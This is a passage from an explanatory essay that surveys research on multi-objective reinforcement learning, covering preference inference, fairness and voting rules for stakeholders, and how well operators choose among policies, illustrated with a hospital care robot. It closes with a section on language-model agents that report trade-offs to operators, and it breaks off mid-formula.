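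In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let a person comparing two runs answer that the first is better, that the second is better, that they are equal or that they are incomparable. Systems often discard comparisons that people decline to settle. Drago and colleagues treat "incomparable" as a sign that the objectives conflict, so a nurse with no settled view can still give a useful answer.

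They also prove a limit on what such answers can reveal. In their model, the chance of each answer depends only on the sum of the differences between the two runs across all objectives and on how widely those differences vary. Suppose one evening is better than another by 1 on compliance, worse by 1 on autonomy and equal on quietness, which gives differences of (1, −1, 0). A different learned reward could give the same two evenings differences of about (0.58, 0.58, −1.15). The sum is still zero and the variation is the same, so both rewards predict the same answers. The transformation that turns the first set of differences into the second preserves the sum and variation for every pair of runs, so no number of comparisons can show which reward is right.

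With two objectives, the answers leave open only which objective is which and how large the conflict between them is. With three or more, infinitely many possibilities fit the answers. A scale that the manufacturer labels "autonomy" might therefore measure a blend of autonomy, compliance and quietness, and an explanation based on it would mislead the nurse. The proof by Drago and colleagues covers their own model of how people answer. A designer can avoid the problem by asking about one objective at a time, if people can judge each one separately.

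### Reading people's reactions

Even simple questions interrupt people's work. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent should read people's reactions instead. It follows a 2023 paper on "AI apology", also led by Hadassah Harland, and extends the review-and-adjust scenario of Hayes and colleagues by having the agent do the reviewing.

The agent starts with a set of trained policies and uses the one that seems most likely to suit the person, or a default for someone new. While acting, it watches for signals such as facial expressions and sounds. If it detects displeasure, it works out which objective is responsible and switches to another policy. It can switch directly to the best policy under its new estimate of the person's preferences, or move one step at a time along the Pareto front. Moving in steps looks steadier but is slower when a large change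 is needed. The agent can also store separate preferences for each user.

One way to turn a reaction into a change in the person's estimated preferences is

$$\Delta_i = \alpha_i\,\zeta\,(R_i^{\text{observed}} - R_i^{\text{ideal}}) - \tau_i,$$

where ζ is the strength of the reaction, α sets how much the estimate moves and τ is a threshold. Suppose the robot insists and the patient frowns, with ζ = −1, α = 0.2, τ = 0 and an ideal score of 1 on both objectives. Compliance is already at its ideal, so its importance doesn't change. Autonomy is 0, so its importance rises by 0.2, and the robot will be less pushy next time.

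If the patient frowned because his back hurt, the formula would make the same change. Harland and colleagues say the framework depends on a model that can correctly detect a mismatch and identify its cause. They suggest that this model should consider the context and the person's history. Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiments, so it provides no evidence that such a model would work well enough.

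They also point out that the agent can correct itself only after it has done something unwelcome, and that changing its behaviour may not make up for the harm. They therefore recommend explanations and some form of repair. On the ward, the robot could apologise to the patient and tell him what it will do differently. People also adapt to the systems they use, so a patient who learns that frowning makes the robot leave could frown to skip his medicine.

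### Keeping the operator able to revise

A patient who has stopped protesting may have given up rather than consented, and a robot that interprets his silence as approval will learn to insist. The robot is also reading the patient's face, although the nurse is responsible for the trade-off. A defender of inference could reply that the robot doesn't have to act on a reaction directly. It could alert the nurse to signs of distress, and the nurse could ask the patient what is wrong.

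Preferences can also change, but MORAL's update treats all answers as evidence about one fixed set of weights. If the nurse gave the same answer to the ten-evening comparison five times, the probability of the lower weight would reach 99%. If she then changed her mind, it would take six opposite answers to make the higher weight more likely. The system could count older answers less, but it would have to ask more often to stay equally certain.

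Once the questions stop, the inferred weights are a fixed scalar reward, with all the limits of one that a designer writes. Unlike a designer, who knows what reward they wrote, a nurse who has answered 25 comparisons has never seen the weights and might not agree with them. Ceyhan's plan for the dispatch system carries the same risk if the company keeps using inferred preferences after its priorities have changed.

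Defenders of inference can answer that steering demands too much attention. The people interviewed in Amsterdam would accept only a couple of rounds of steering for a route they were about to travel. A nurse with twelve patients can't steer the robot through every refusal. Harland and colleagues add that no system can know a new user's preferences with certainty, so it will always need to make corrections afterwards.

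This is a good argument for inferring preferences in routine cases, but the system can still ask for approval before adopting a new policy. After the nurse answers the question about explaining, the system could tell her that the robot will now leave whenever a patient refuses a dose. She might not know how to interpret a compliance weight of 0.61, but she would see at once that this policy isn't what she asked for.

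## When several stakeholders disagree

Even when the nurse gets the policy she asked for, other people bear most of its drawbacks. A robot that insists may shorten her list of missed doses, but the patient loses his say in the matter and the people in the next beds are kept awake. By choosing a policy, the nurse can accept its drawbacks for herself but not on the patient's behalf. This is the main reason not to let one operator settle such trade-offs alone. Hayes and colleagues likewise expected a council or government, not the gate operator, to decide how to run the reservoir.

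### Two ways to represent people

Vamplew and colleagues describe two ways for an algorithm to represent what different people want. The simpler one gives each stakeholder a single objective, so the vector reward has one number per person. A hospital with 200 stakeholders would need 200 objectives, far more than most algorithms can handle.

The alternative keeps shared objectives, such as compliance and autonomy, and gives each person a separate utility function over them. A collective rule then combines the utilities. Suppose the patient puts 20% of the weight on compliance and his daughter puts 90% on it:

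| Action | Patient's utility | Daughter's utility | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, insist | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| a3, call the nurse | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| a4, keep reminding | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| a5, explain and ask again | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| a2, accept and leave | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The patient wants the robot to leave, and his daughter wants it to insist. A rule that maximises the lower of their two utilities selects option a5, which neither of them would have chosen. No weighted sum of compliance and autonomy selects a5, so averaging the two people's weights would have missed this compromise.

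With shared objectives, the robot can also reuse its policies when a new patient arrives. But the hospital needs a utility function for every person, and learning even one person's preferences can take many questions. In 2024, Vamplew and colleagues knew of no agent that combined several shared values with a separate utility function for each stakeholder. They considered PRISM a step towards one. PRISM is a collection of feedback on language models that records how much each participant cares about qualities such as safety and creativity. It is entirely in English and its participants were online workers, so it leaves out many stakeholders.

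### Gini and Nash welfare

A welfare rule turns everyone's utilities into one number. The generalised Gini rule sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight:

$$\text{Gini}(\mathbf{u}) = w_1 u_{(1)} + w_2 u_{(2)} + \cdots + w_n u_{(n)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \cdots > w_n > 0,$$

where $u_{(1)}$ is the utility of whoever fares worst. The Nash rule multiplies the utilities of all *n* people and takes the *n*th root:

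$$\text{Nash}(\mathbf{u}) = (u_1 \times u_2 \times \cdots \times u_n)^{1/n}.$$

Suppose policy A gives three people utilities of 9, 9 and 1, and policy B gives them 6, 6 and 5. With Gini weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, A scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.1 × 9 = 4.2, and B scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 6 = 5.4.

| Rule | Policy A (9, 9, 1) | Policy B (6, 6, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 19 | 17 |
| Gini | 4.2 | 5.4 |
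| Nash | 4.3 | 5.6 |

The sum favours A because two people gain 3 each while the third loses only 4. The other two rules favour B because they give a gain more weight when the person has little.

Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons to call the Gini rule fair. A policy ranks higher under the rule if it makes everyone better off. It also ranks higher if it transfers utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one, as long as the transfer doesn't simply swap their positions. Finally, exchanging two people's utilities doesn't change a policy's ranking.

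Ignoring stakeholders' identities is sometimes undesirable. On the ward, it gives the patient no more say over his own treatment than the person in the next bed has. Vamplew and colleagues mention an extended Gini rule that lets a designer prioritise certain people, but the designer then has to decide who they are.

Siddique and colleagues also show that policies can be fairer if they choose actions at random or depend on what people have received so far. A robot that insists on one evening in three, chosen at random, and otherwise leaves gives the patient and his daughter an average utility of 0.67 each. Under a5 the lower of their two utilities is 0.61, so the random policy is fairer by that measure, but the patient still has to put up with the evenings when the robot insists.

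### Voting on policies

Welfare rules assume that one person's utility of 5 means the same as another's. Suppose the third person's utilities come from a questionnaire with a different scale. If it doubles her numbers, the sum switches to B, by 22 to 20. If it adds 5 to them, the Gini rule switches to A, by 7.2 to 6.4, and so does the Nash rule, by 7.9 to 7.1. Her own ranking of the policies is the same throughout. (Vamplew and colleagues cite an argument that the Nash rule doesn't depend on the scale of people's utilities. This is true of multiplying them but not of adding to them.)

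*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) describes comparing rewards between people as a serious problem for systems that learn those rewards by watching them. Doubling someone's reward, or adding a constant to it, leaves their best policy unchanged, so you can't tell from their behaviour which version is right. The paper therefore adapts voting rules, which need only each person's ranking of the policies.

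One such rule is the Borda count. With five options, a voter gives 4 points to her favourite, 3 to the next and so on down to 0. Suppose the nurse ranks actions by the lower of their compliance and autonomy scores, and the patient and daughter rank them by the utilities above:

| Action | Patient | Nurse | Daughter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a5, explain and ask again | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| a2, accept and leave | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
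| a4, keep reminding | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| a3, call the nurse | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| a1, insist | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Counting only first choices would produce a three-way tie. Option a5 wins the Borda count because two voters rank it highly and the third doesn't rank it last.

Nobody could rank the millions of policies in a larger problem. Alamdari and colleagues therefore represent each policy as a point that records how often the agent takes each action in each state. Together, the points for all possible policies, including those that choose actions at random, fill a many-dimensional solid. A person's score for a policy is the share of the solid's volume made up of policies she likes less. If those policies make up 80% of the volume, her score is 0.8.

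The Borda rule picks the policy with the highest total of these scores. Approval voting picks the policy whose score reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, for the most people. The max-quantile rule picks the policy whose lowest score is highest. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, however much people disagree, some policy is at least as good for each of them as about 37% of the alternatives.

The simulation used to test these rules has an inspector who watches over five warehouses but can visit only one at a time. The stakeholders cared about different warehouses and measured the harm from incidents on different scales. The table shows averages over ten versions of the problem. The Gini index, unlike the Gini rule, measures inequality, and 0 means that everyone does equally well.

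| Rule | Gini index, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini index, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Help the worst-off | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, threshold 0.8 | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, threshold 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

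Under the sum rule, one person's rewards had almost no influence. However, the researchers judged every rule on results rescaled so that each person's worst policy counts as 0 and best as 1, while the sum and the worst-off rule used rewards whose scales differed between people. This difference probably explains some of the gap, and rescaling the rewards first might have closed much of it.

The voting rules don't require people's rewards to share a scale, but they still involve comparisons between people. Because rankings don't show how strongly anyone feels, max-quantile treats the patient's 80th percentile as equivalent to his daughter's, even if he dreads the alternatives and she hardly minds them.

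Voting doesn't automatically protect minorities either. In a straight vote between A and B, A wins by two to one. Alamdari and colleagues also adapt a rule that protects minorities better by letting any group veto a share of the policies in proportion to its size. They acknowledge that people may gain by misreporting their preferences, though this is harder when the system infers preferences from behaviour. Their methods would also need better algorithms to handle more than thousands of people, states and actions.

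### Groups with different values

A single policy for everyone may be unnecessary if people want different things and the agent can treat them differently. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, present an algorithm that sorts people into groups and learns a policy for each group:

1. People compare pairs of runs. They say which run is better on each value, such as safety or comfort, and which they prefer overall.
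2. The algorithm learns a reward for each value, which everyone shares, and a set of weights for each group.
3. It moves each person to the group whose weights best match their answers, then updates the rewards and weights.
4. It trains policies for those weights and asks people about new runs, which it collects as it learns.

The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much they care about it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give medicine as an example of such agreement. The assumption may not hold for the care robot, because the patient and the nurse could disagree about whether a second reminder violates the patient's autonomy at all.

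In one simulated test, firefighters had to balance professionalism against saving lives no matter what. The researchers created 15 artificial people with five different sets of weights. Over ten runs, the algorithm usually found four groups and sometimes five. On average, the groups' preferences matched those of their members in 96.8% of new comparisons, compared with 92.2% for an earlier method by Mu and colleagues. In a driving test with three values and 28 artificial people, the figures were 90.8% and 89.0%.

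The tests used only simulated people, whose preferences were all weighted sums, as the algorithm assumes. On average, just under half of the firefighter groups' policies were exactly on the best known front, and the rest were close to it. The driving test started with 14 sets of weights and ended with four to six groups, so some people got a policy based on weights that weren't theirs. People with unusual values are most at risk of this.

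Grouping works best when groups don't have to share a decision. Two hospitals could run different policies, but the patient and his daughter might belong to different groups, and the robot at his bedside can follow only one policy at a time.

### A fixed rule or an operator's judgement

A collective rule protects the patient in a way the nurse's goodwill does not. If the hospital adopts the Gini rule, the worst-off person gets the same weight even on a busy shift. People can also inspect the rule in advance and object to it.

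But someone has to set the Gini weights. With weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the rule still gives the most weight to whoever is worst off, yet it scores A above B, 5.8 to 5.6. The rule is therefore a fixed trade-off like any other, and the designer who chose its weights may never meet the person who gets 1. Vamplew and colleagues warn that a utility function written in advance for all parties may represent average preferences and neglect minority views. Voting on the policies partly avoids this, but a ward can't hold a vote whenever a patient refuses a pill, and they note that voting takes time and has well-known limitations.

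An operator can respond to facts that no rule anticipated. A nurse, for example, may know that a patient is confused tonight, or that his daughter has misunderstood what his drug does. But the nurse may also favour her own side in the disagreement. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) cites experiments by Köbis and colleagues (2025), who found that people asked for more dishonesty when they could give a machine general goals or training examples than when they had to direct each action. Machines also carried out fully unethical instructions much more often than human delegates did.

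Choosing a policy resembles setting a general goal, since the nurse doesn't have to tell the robot to wear down a particular patient. Those experiments are only indirect evidence, because they concerned dishonesty rather than conflicts between stakeholders, but they suggest that an operator may find it easier to choose a harsh policy than to be harsh in person.

### Showing the operator who gains and who loses

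One compromise is to remove the least fair options, show the operator what each remaining option means for each person, and let her choose. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2024) removes options using a test that adds up utilities from the worst-off person upwards. The running totals are 1, 10 and 19 for A, and 5, 11 and 17 for B. B is higher at the first two steps and A at the last, so neither is removed. A policy C that gives (9, 8, 2) has totals of 2, 10 and 19. Its first total is higher than A's and the others are equal, so C dominates A. Any Gini rule would also prefer C to A, whatever its weights.

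The operator can loosen the test with a single setting, but even the strictest version keeps some very unequal policies. Michailidis and colleagues point out that it keeps (8, 0) alongside (3, 4) because (8, 0) has the higher total. They applied their method to planning transport lines in Xi'an and Amsterdam, with neighbourhoods divided by house price into up to ten groups, and report that it did better than common alternatives, particularly with many groups.

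*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that looks for a short menu of policies. The menu is meant to include a nearly best policy for every value of *p* up to 1, where *p* is the single parameter of a family of welfare rules. The rule is the average at *p* = 1 and the Nash rule at *p* = 0, and it approaches the utility of the worst-off person as *p* falls further. Between A and B, A is better when *p* is above about 0.61 and B is better below that.

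A menu that only guarantees a nearly best option can hide a real disagreement. B alone achieves at least 89% of the best available score for every *p*, so a menu with a tolerance of 15% could leave A out. The two people who would have received 9 under A might want to know that it was an option.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on data from ARMMAN, an Indian organisation that sends health messages to mothers by phone. Health workers can call only some of the mothers each week, and a policy decides which ones. A single policy achieved at least 92% of the best score under every rule tested, and two achieved 98%. Yet the three policies in a sample menu had noticeably different effects on mothers of different ages and levels of education, so staff who saw only the overall scores might think the choice hardly mattered.

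The programme is real, but the study was a secondary analysis using policies trained beforehand, so it doesn't show which policy staff would choose or how they would defend their choice to the mothers who received fewer calls. The method also doesn't require staff to give a reason for their choice.

A hospital could add that requirement without asking the nurse to justify every decision. A collective rule could set the default, and she would give a reason only when she departed from it. If the rule recommended a5 and she chose a1, she would have to explain why the patient's utility should fall from 0.68 to 0.20. A senior doctor could check whether the drug was really urgent that night. If she said the ward was short of staff, the hospital would learn that its staffing problem was leaving the patient worse off.

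## How well people choose among policies

A nurse can explain her choice of policy only if she knows what the robot will do under it. Operator choice rests on the assumption that a person who sees several policies can pick one that suits her. Suppose an algorithm has produced four policies for the care robot, and the nurse sees only their average scores:

| Policy | Compliance | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
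| P1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| P2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| P3 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| P4 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

None of the four policies dominates another. P1 and P2 have similar scores, and a nurse who wants to avoid extremes may prefer P2 because its scores are more balanced. But P1 explains the risk to every patient who refuses a dose, whereas P2 insists with one patient in three and leaves the others alone. P3 keeps reminding every patient, and P4 insists with two patients in three and leaves the rest alone. By choosing P2, the nurse would get the extreme behaviour she wanted to avoid, and she could not tell this from the table.

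### Similar scores, different behaviour

Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, developed a diagnostic that looks for pairs like P1 and P2. It has four steps:

1. Record 50 runs of each policy.
2. Use a neural network to turn the states and actions in each run into three numbers, so that similar runs end up close together. The network doesn't see the rewards.
3. Average these numbers over the runs to give each policy a position in a "behaviour space".
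4. For policies with neighbouring scores, compare the distance between their scores with the distance between their behaviours.

The program flags pairs whose scores are close but whose behaviours are far apart, and a person then inspects them.

Two overall figures show how well scores predict behaviour across the whole set. One is called trustworthiness:

$$T = 1 - \frac{2}{Nk(2N-3k-1)} \times (\text{sum of penalties}),$$

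where *N* is the number of policies and *k* is the number of neighbours to check. For each policy, the program finds the *k* policies that behave most like it. If one of these is not also among the *k* closest in score, the penalty is its rank by closeness in score, minus *k*.

On the ward, *N* is 4, and *k* can be 1. Suppose P1 behaves most like P3, because both treat every patient the same way, and P2 behaves most like P4. P3 is only the second closest to P1 in score, so P1's penalty is 1. The penalties for P2, P3 and P4 are 2, 2 and 1. The four penalties add up to 6, so *T* is 1 − (2/16) × 6 = 0.25, far below the maximum of 1. The other figure, continuity, measures whether policies with the closest scores also behave alike.

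Mone and colleagues tested the diagnostic on a version of Deep Sea Treasure with treasure on both sides of the submarine. Policies with similar scores can send the submarine in opposite directions, and trustworthiness and continuity were only 0.51 and 0.47, compared with about 1 for both when the treasure lay along a smooth curve. They give the example of a designer who forgot to make avoiding hostile territory on the left side an objective. An operator could not tell from the scores which policies cross that territory.

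There can be important exceptions even when the overall figures are high. For a simulated hopping robot with 160 policies, both figures were about 0.95, but in one flagged pair, one policy lunged forward with large, abrupt movements while the other stayed more upright and moved smoothly. In a flagged pair for a running robot, the researchers could hardly see a difference, so a flag doesn't always mean that the operator has something to decide.

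Averaging the runs could also hide the problem with P2. If insisting is at one end of the behaviour space and leaving is at the other, the average for a policy that mixes them is somewhere in the middle, perhaps close to explaining. The program would also have to compare the spread of the runs. Mone and colleagues designed the method so that others can replace the averaging step.

They judged the flagged pairs by watching five runs of each policy themselves, and did not test whether the diagnostic helps operators choose better. They also stress that it can't determine whether a difference in behaviour matters, because that depends on what the people affected care about.

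### Summaries and explanations of behaviour

With 160 policies, an operator may need a shorter list before she can inspect anything. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, group policies by both scores and behaviour. To summarise a policy's behaviour, they use an existing method called Highlights, which finds the states where the choice of action matters most. The importance of a state *s* is

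$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where *Q* is the total reward the agent expects after taking action *a*. If a patient refuses an antibiotic, the best action might be worth 9 and the worst 2, so the importance is 7. For a painkiller the values might be 5 and 4, so the importance is only 1. The summary would show the antibiotic and probably leave out the painkiller.

Each policy is represented by its five most important states from 50 runs, which the operator can watch as short video clips. An algorithm then groups the policies in several ways, some based more on scores and others more on behaviour.

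In a simulated motorway task, the car had to drive fast, avoid collisions and keep to the right. The algorithm found 12 policies, all of which avoided collisions well. In most comparisons, groups based on the policies' scores matched groups based on their behaviour little better than chance. Videos of the policies showed differences that the scores did not, such as slowing down during lane changes or following other cars closely.

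For operators without technical training, Osika and colleagues suggest showing one representative policy from each group. This shortens the list but can hide the differences the method was meant to reveal. In the motorway task, three fast policies had similar scores. Two overtook readily, while the third stayed far behind the car in front and overtook cautiously. Even the grouping that balanced scores and behaviour put all three together, so an operator shown one representative would not learn that she could choose between these driving styles.

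A different kind of explanation shows which parts of a policy's behaviour produce its trade-off. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) records an agent's runs, cuts them into stretches of 20 steps and groups similar stretches. It trains one model to imitate the agent using all the recordings, then trains other models that each leave out one group. If a model trained without a group is faster but uses more energy, the behaviour in that group was probably saving energy and slowing the agent down.

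For a simulated running robot with equal weights on speed and energy saving, the results were:

| Recordings used | Speed score | Energy-saving score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without group 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without group 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without group 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

In group 0 the robot took small, slow hops, and leaving out this group made it 34% faster. Groups 1 and 2 contained longer, faster strides. Leaving out group 2 slowed the robot, as expected, but leaving out group 1 made it faster, which the description of the strides doesn't explain. The paper's discussion also misstates the direction of group 0's effect at one point, so an operator would need to see the figures as well as the verbal explanation.

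These explanations describe an imitation of the agent, which may behave differently from the original. For the running robot, the imitation built from all the recordings was about 10% slower than the original. In a swimming task with a 25% weight on speed, the imitation scored 36% higher on speed than the original. That difference was larger than the effect of leaving out any group of recordings. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They checked the explanations against the recorded movements but did not ask operators to use them. Osika and colleagues did not test their summaries with users either, and they call such studies a critical next step.

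### Explanations tested with people

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) tested explanations with people in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*. Their robot drives through a building, and its objectives are to be quick, avoid collisions and not disturb the occupants. It explains its route by describing an alternative that is better on one objective and saying what would get worse. For example, another route might be five minutes shorter but add 0.4 expected collisions.

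To find an alternative, the program requires a certain improvement on one objective and looks for the best non-dominated plan that achieves it. If the care robot planned to leave (a2), the program could require a compliance score of at least 0.6 and would find a5. The program also excludes random policies, partly because they are harder to describe.

The explanation reports disturbance in words and counts instead of as a total penalty. For example, the robot might say that it will be somewhat intrusive at two places and not intrusive at five. This would help with P2, because the nurse learns much more from "insists with one patient in three" than from an autonomy score of 0.67.

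In the experiment, participants had to decide whether the robot's plan was the best available for a given preference. Sukkerd and colleagues report that the explanations significantly improved both the accuracy of these judgements and participants' confidence in them. It is important that accuracy rose along with confidence, because an explanation that raised only confidence would make mistakes harder to catch.

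However, judging one plan is easier than choosing among many. The explanation also ends with the robot's judgment that the improvement is not worth the losses on other objectives. This helps someone who wants to understand the robot's reasons, but an operator who is supposed to decide for herself might just adopt the robot's judgment.

Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, studied a task closer to choosing among policies. Their program lets a user revise a plan repeatedly and ask why the plan doesn't meet a certain goal, and it answers by naming conflicting goals. In their example, two trucks with limited fuel deliver packages. If the user asks why a truck takes a particular road, the program may answer that avoiding the road would prevent two of the packages from being carried in the same truck.

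Before the user starts, the program calculates every minimal conflict, which is a set of goals that no plan can meet together, though dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. On the ward, the nurse might learn that the robot can meet any two of three goals but not all three. She could then stop looking for a plan that meets them all and decide which goal to give up.

The researchers compared using the program with and without explanations. The participants were six planning researchers from a group at their university, who knew the theory but had not used the program before. Each goal was worth a set number of points, so participants had a clear reason to prefer some plans to others. Eifler and Hoffmann admit that this contradicts their assumption that people's preferences are hard to express as a utility function, but without points non-experts would have had no reason to care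 which packages arrived.

They call the result encouraging but preliminary. With so few participants, luck is hard to rule out, since six coin tosses give at least five heads 11% of the time. Planning researchers probably also understand a list of conflicting goals better than a nurse would at the end of a shift.

User tests like these are rare. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods that help people choose among solutions, found few systematic studies of who the decision-makers are and what help they need. Much of the work relied on researchers' assumptions or, at best, anecdotes.

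### Starting points, order and the number of options

The survey cites research by Warren and colleagues (2011) suggesting that preferences depend on context and that people often work them out while choosing. If so, the way a program presents the options could change which one the nurse wants.

One risk is anchoring, in which a person's final choice stays too close to her starting point. Suppose the nurse starts with a2 and asks for more compliance. The program offers a5, and she accepts it. If she starts with a1 and asks for more autonomy, the program might offer a3 and then a4, and she might stop there. The nurse and her options are the same in both cases, but the patient gets an explanation in the first and repeated reminders in the second. The travellers in Amsterdam, who would often settle for a satisfactory route, run the same risk.

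Options that a person would never choose can also affect which one they pick. Suppose the nurse tends to pick the middle of a list. In order of compliance, the five actions are a1, a3, a4, a5 and a2, so she picks a4. If the manufacturer sets the autonomy minimum at 0.4, only a4, a5 and a2 remain, so she picks a5 even though a4 is still available.

Researchers could detect such effects by showing different people the same options in different orders and with different starting points. Most simulated users can't replace people in this test. A program that scores each option with a fixed utility function gives a5 the same score whether it appears first or last. Order might influence a language model that plays the operator, as in Ceyhan's experiment, but not necessarily in the way it influences a person.

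A more basic problem is the number of options. Osika and colleagues note that five objectives can produce hundreds of solutions. A common display uses a separate chart for each pair of objectives, so four objectives need six charts and ten need 45. Osika's team cites an experiment in which Dy and colleagues (2022) compared four common types of chart and found a limit on how many dimensions a person can consider at once.

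Much of the work on algorithms aims to find more policies, with smaller gaps between them. The extra policies help an operator only if she can tell them apart and has time to look at them. The best list for her may therefore be shorter than the most complete one, although someone then has to decide what to leave out.

Comparing two options at a time makes choosing easier, but the program has to select the pairs well. Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, warn that a program that always presents the current favourite can get stuck on an option that is better than similar ones but worse than a very different one. Their program also presents options whose value to the person is still uncertain.

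It represents the answers as a decision tree, which the operator can read. For the nurse, the tree might first separate options with autonomy below 0.4 from the rest, and then rank those with compliance of at least 0.55 higher. If she disagrees with either step, she can see where the tree misrepresents her preferences. The main experiments used synthetic test problems, so they test how well the program searches but don't show how well people answer or whether people notice mistakes in the tree.

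### Three measures of a good choice

Researchers can ask whether a person is satisfied with her choice, whether she chooses consistently, or whether her choice agrees with a known utility function. A nurse can do well on the first two and badly on the third. Suppose she judges actions by the lower of their two scores, so a5 is best at 0.6, but she chooses a2, at 0.5. She may be satisfied because nobody showed her a5, and she may choose a2 every time. On a scale from her worst action (a1, at 0) to her best, her shortfall is

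$$\frac{0.6 - 0.5}{0.6 - 0} \approx 17\%.$$

Satisfaction is the easiest to measure, since researchers only have to ask. But someone can be pleased with a policy because she enjoyed using the program or misunderstood what the policy does. The nurse who picked P2 would probably have given it a good rating before she saw the robot insist.

Checking whether a person chooses consistently can reveal careless choices, provided that researchers vary the order of the options. Someone who always takes the first policy on the list looks perfectly consistent if the order never changes. But a person who changes her mind hasn't always made a mistake. She may have learned something about the patients, or she may regard two options as on a par.

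Comparing a person's choice with a known utility function shows most clearly whether they found the best option. This is easy to do with simulated users, because the researchers write the function themselves. The tests of ParetoChat and of preference-guided route planning both used this measure, and neither had people making the choices. Eifler and Hoffmann gave their participants points for the same purpose, and Sukkerd and colleagues used a stated preference to decide which judgements were correct.

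A person who follows an assigned preference doesn't have to work out what she wants. A good result therefore shows that she can find the right policy once her priorities are clear, but not that she can form those priorities while looking at a list of policies, which operator choice often requires.

### A study with trained operators

A convincing study would need people who do the job, such as ward nurses, and policies with known differences in behaviour. In the first part, each nurse would get a set of priorities in plain language, such as a hospital's rules on refused doses, and choose the policy that fits them best. The researchers would know the best policy, so they could measure how far her choice fell short of it. In the second part, she would choose according to her own priorities, then watch recordings of the chosen policy and its closest alternatives and say whether she wanted to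 switch.

Some nurses would see only a table of scores, while others would also see recordings or an explanation of what each alternative would make worse. The options should include pairs like P1 and P2, since a table may work well when similar scores mean similar behaviour. Researchers would vary the order, the starting policy and the number of options, and ask the nurses to choose again a few weeks later.

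The study would have to be much larger than Eifler and Hoffmann's. Suppose 60% of nurses given a table chose the best policy, compared with 75% of nurses given recordings. If each nurse made one choice, researchers would need about 150 nurses in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Having each nurse make several choices would reduce that number.

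An evaluation should also compare the nurses' choices with a good default chosen by the manufacturer. If that default suits 60% of nurses, letting them choose is better only if more than 60% end up with a policy that suits them. The size of the mistakes also matters, because a nurse who picks a4 instead of a5 does less harm than one who picks P2 without knowing that under P2 the agent insists with a third of her patients.

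## AI agents that report trade-offs and ask before acting

The nurse on the ward chooses from policies that an algorithm has already computed and scored. But an agent built on a language model usually gets a task in ordinary language, takes dozens of steps and may run into a conflict that nobody foresaw. No algorithm has computed a Pareto front for that conflict, so the operator has to learn about her options from the agent, which may not report the conflict.

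Suppose the hospital's database manager asks an agent to move the medication records to a new system over the weekend. She wants little downtime, a low cost and no lost data. Partway through, the agent finds that some old records don't convert properly. It can continue in three ways, with these made-up figures:

| Option | Downtime | Cost | Chance of losing records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the system down and copy it | 6 hours | $2,000 | 0.1% |
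| Copy it while staff keep using it | 30 minutes | $2,000 | 2% |
| Run the old and new systems together for a week | 30 minutes | $15,000 | 0.1% |

None of these options dominates another, and the manager's instructions don't settle the choice because she didn't know about the old records.

The operator's priorities could also change during a long task. In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that manages a team of people and other agents for someone whose weights on cost, speed and quality may shift. They tested managers based on GPT-5 in 20 simulated workflows. The managers could reach the goal, respect the constraints or finish quickly, but could not reliably do all three, though newer models may do better.

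### When a question is worth the interruption

The agent could guess what the manager would choose. Suppose losing the records would be as bad for her as losing $1 million, so a 2% chance of it costs $20,000 on average. An hour of downtime costs $500 on a quiet weekend and $5,000 when the emergency department is busy. These are the total expected costs:

| Option | Quiet weekend | Busy weekend |
|---|---|---|
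| Shut down | $6,000 | $33,000 |
| Copy while in use | $22,250 | $24,500 |
| Run both systems | $16,250 | $18,500 |

If the agent puts the chance of a quiet weekend at 80%, its best guess is to shut the system down. If the weekend turns out to be busy, that costs $14,500 more than running both systems. The expected loss from guessing is therefore 0.2 × $14,500, or $2,900. If a question takes up $100 of the manager's time, the agent should ask. More generally, asking is worthwhile when

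$$(1-p)\,L > c,$$

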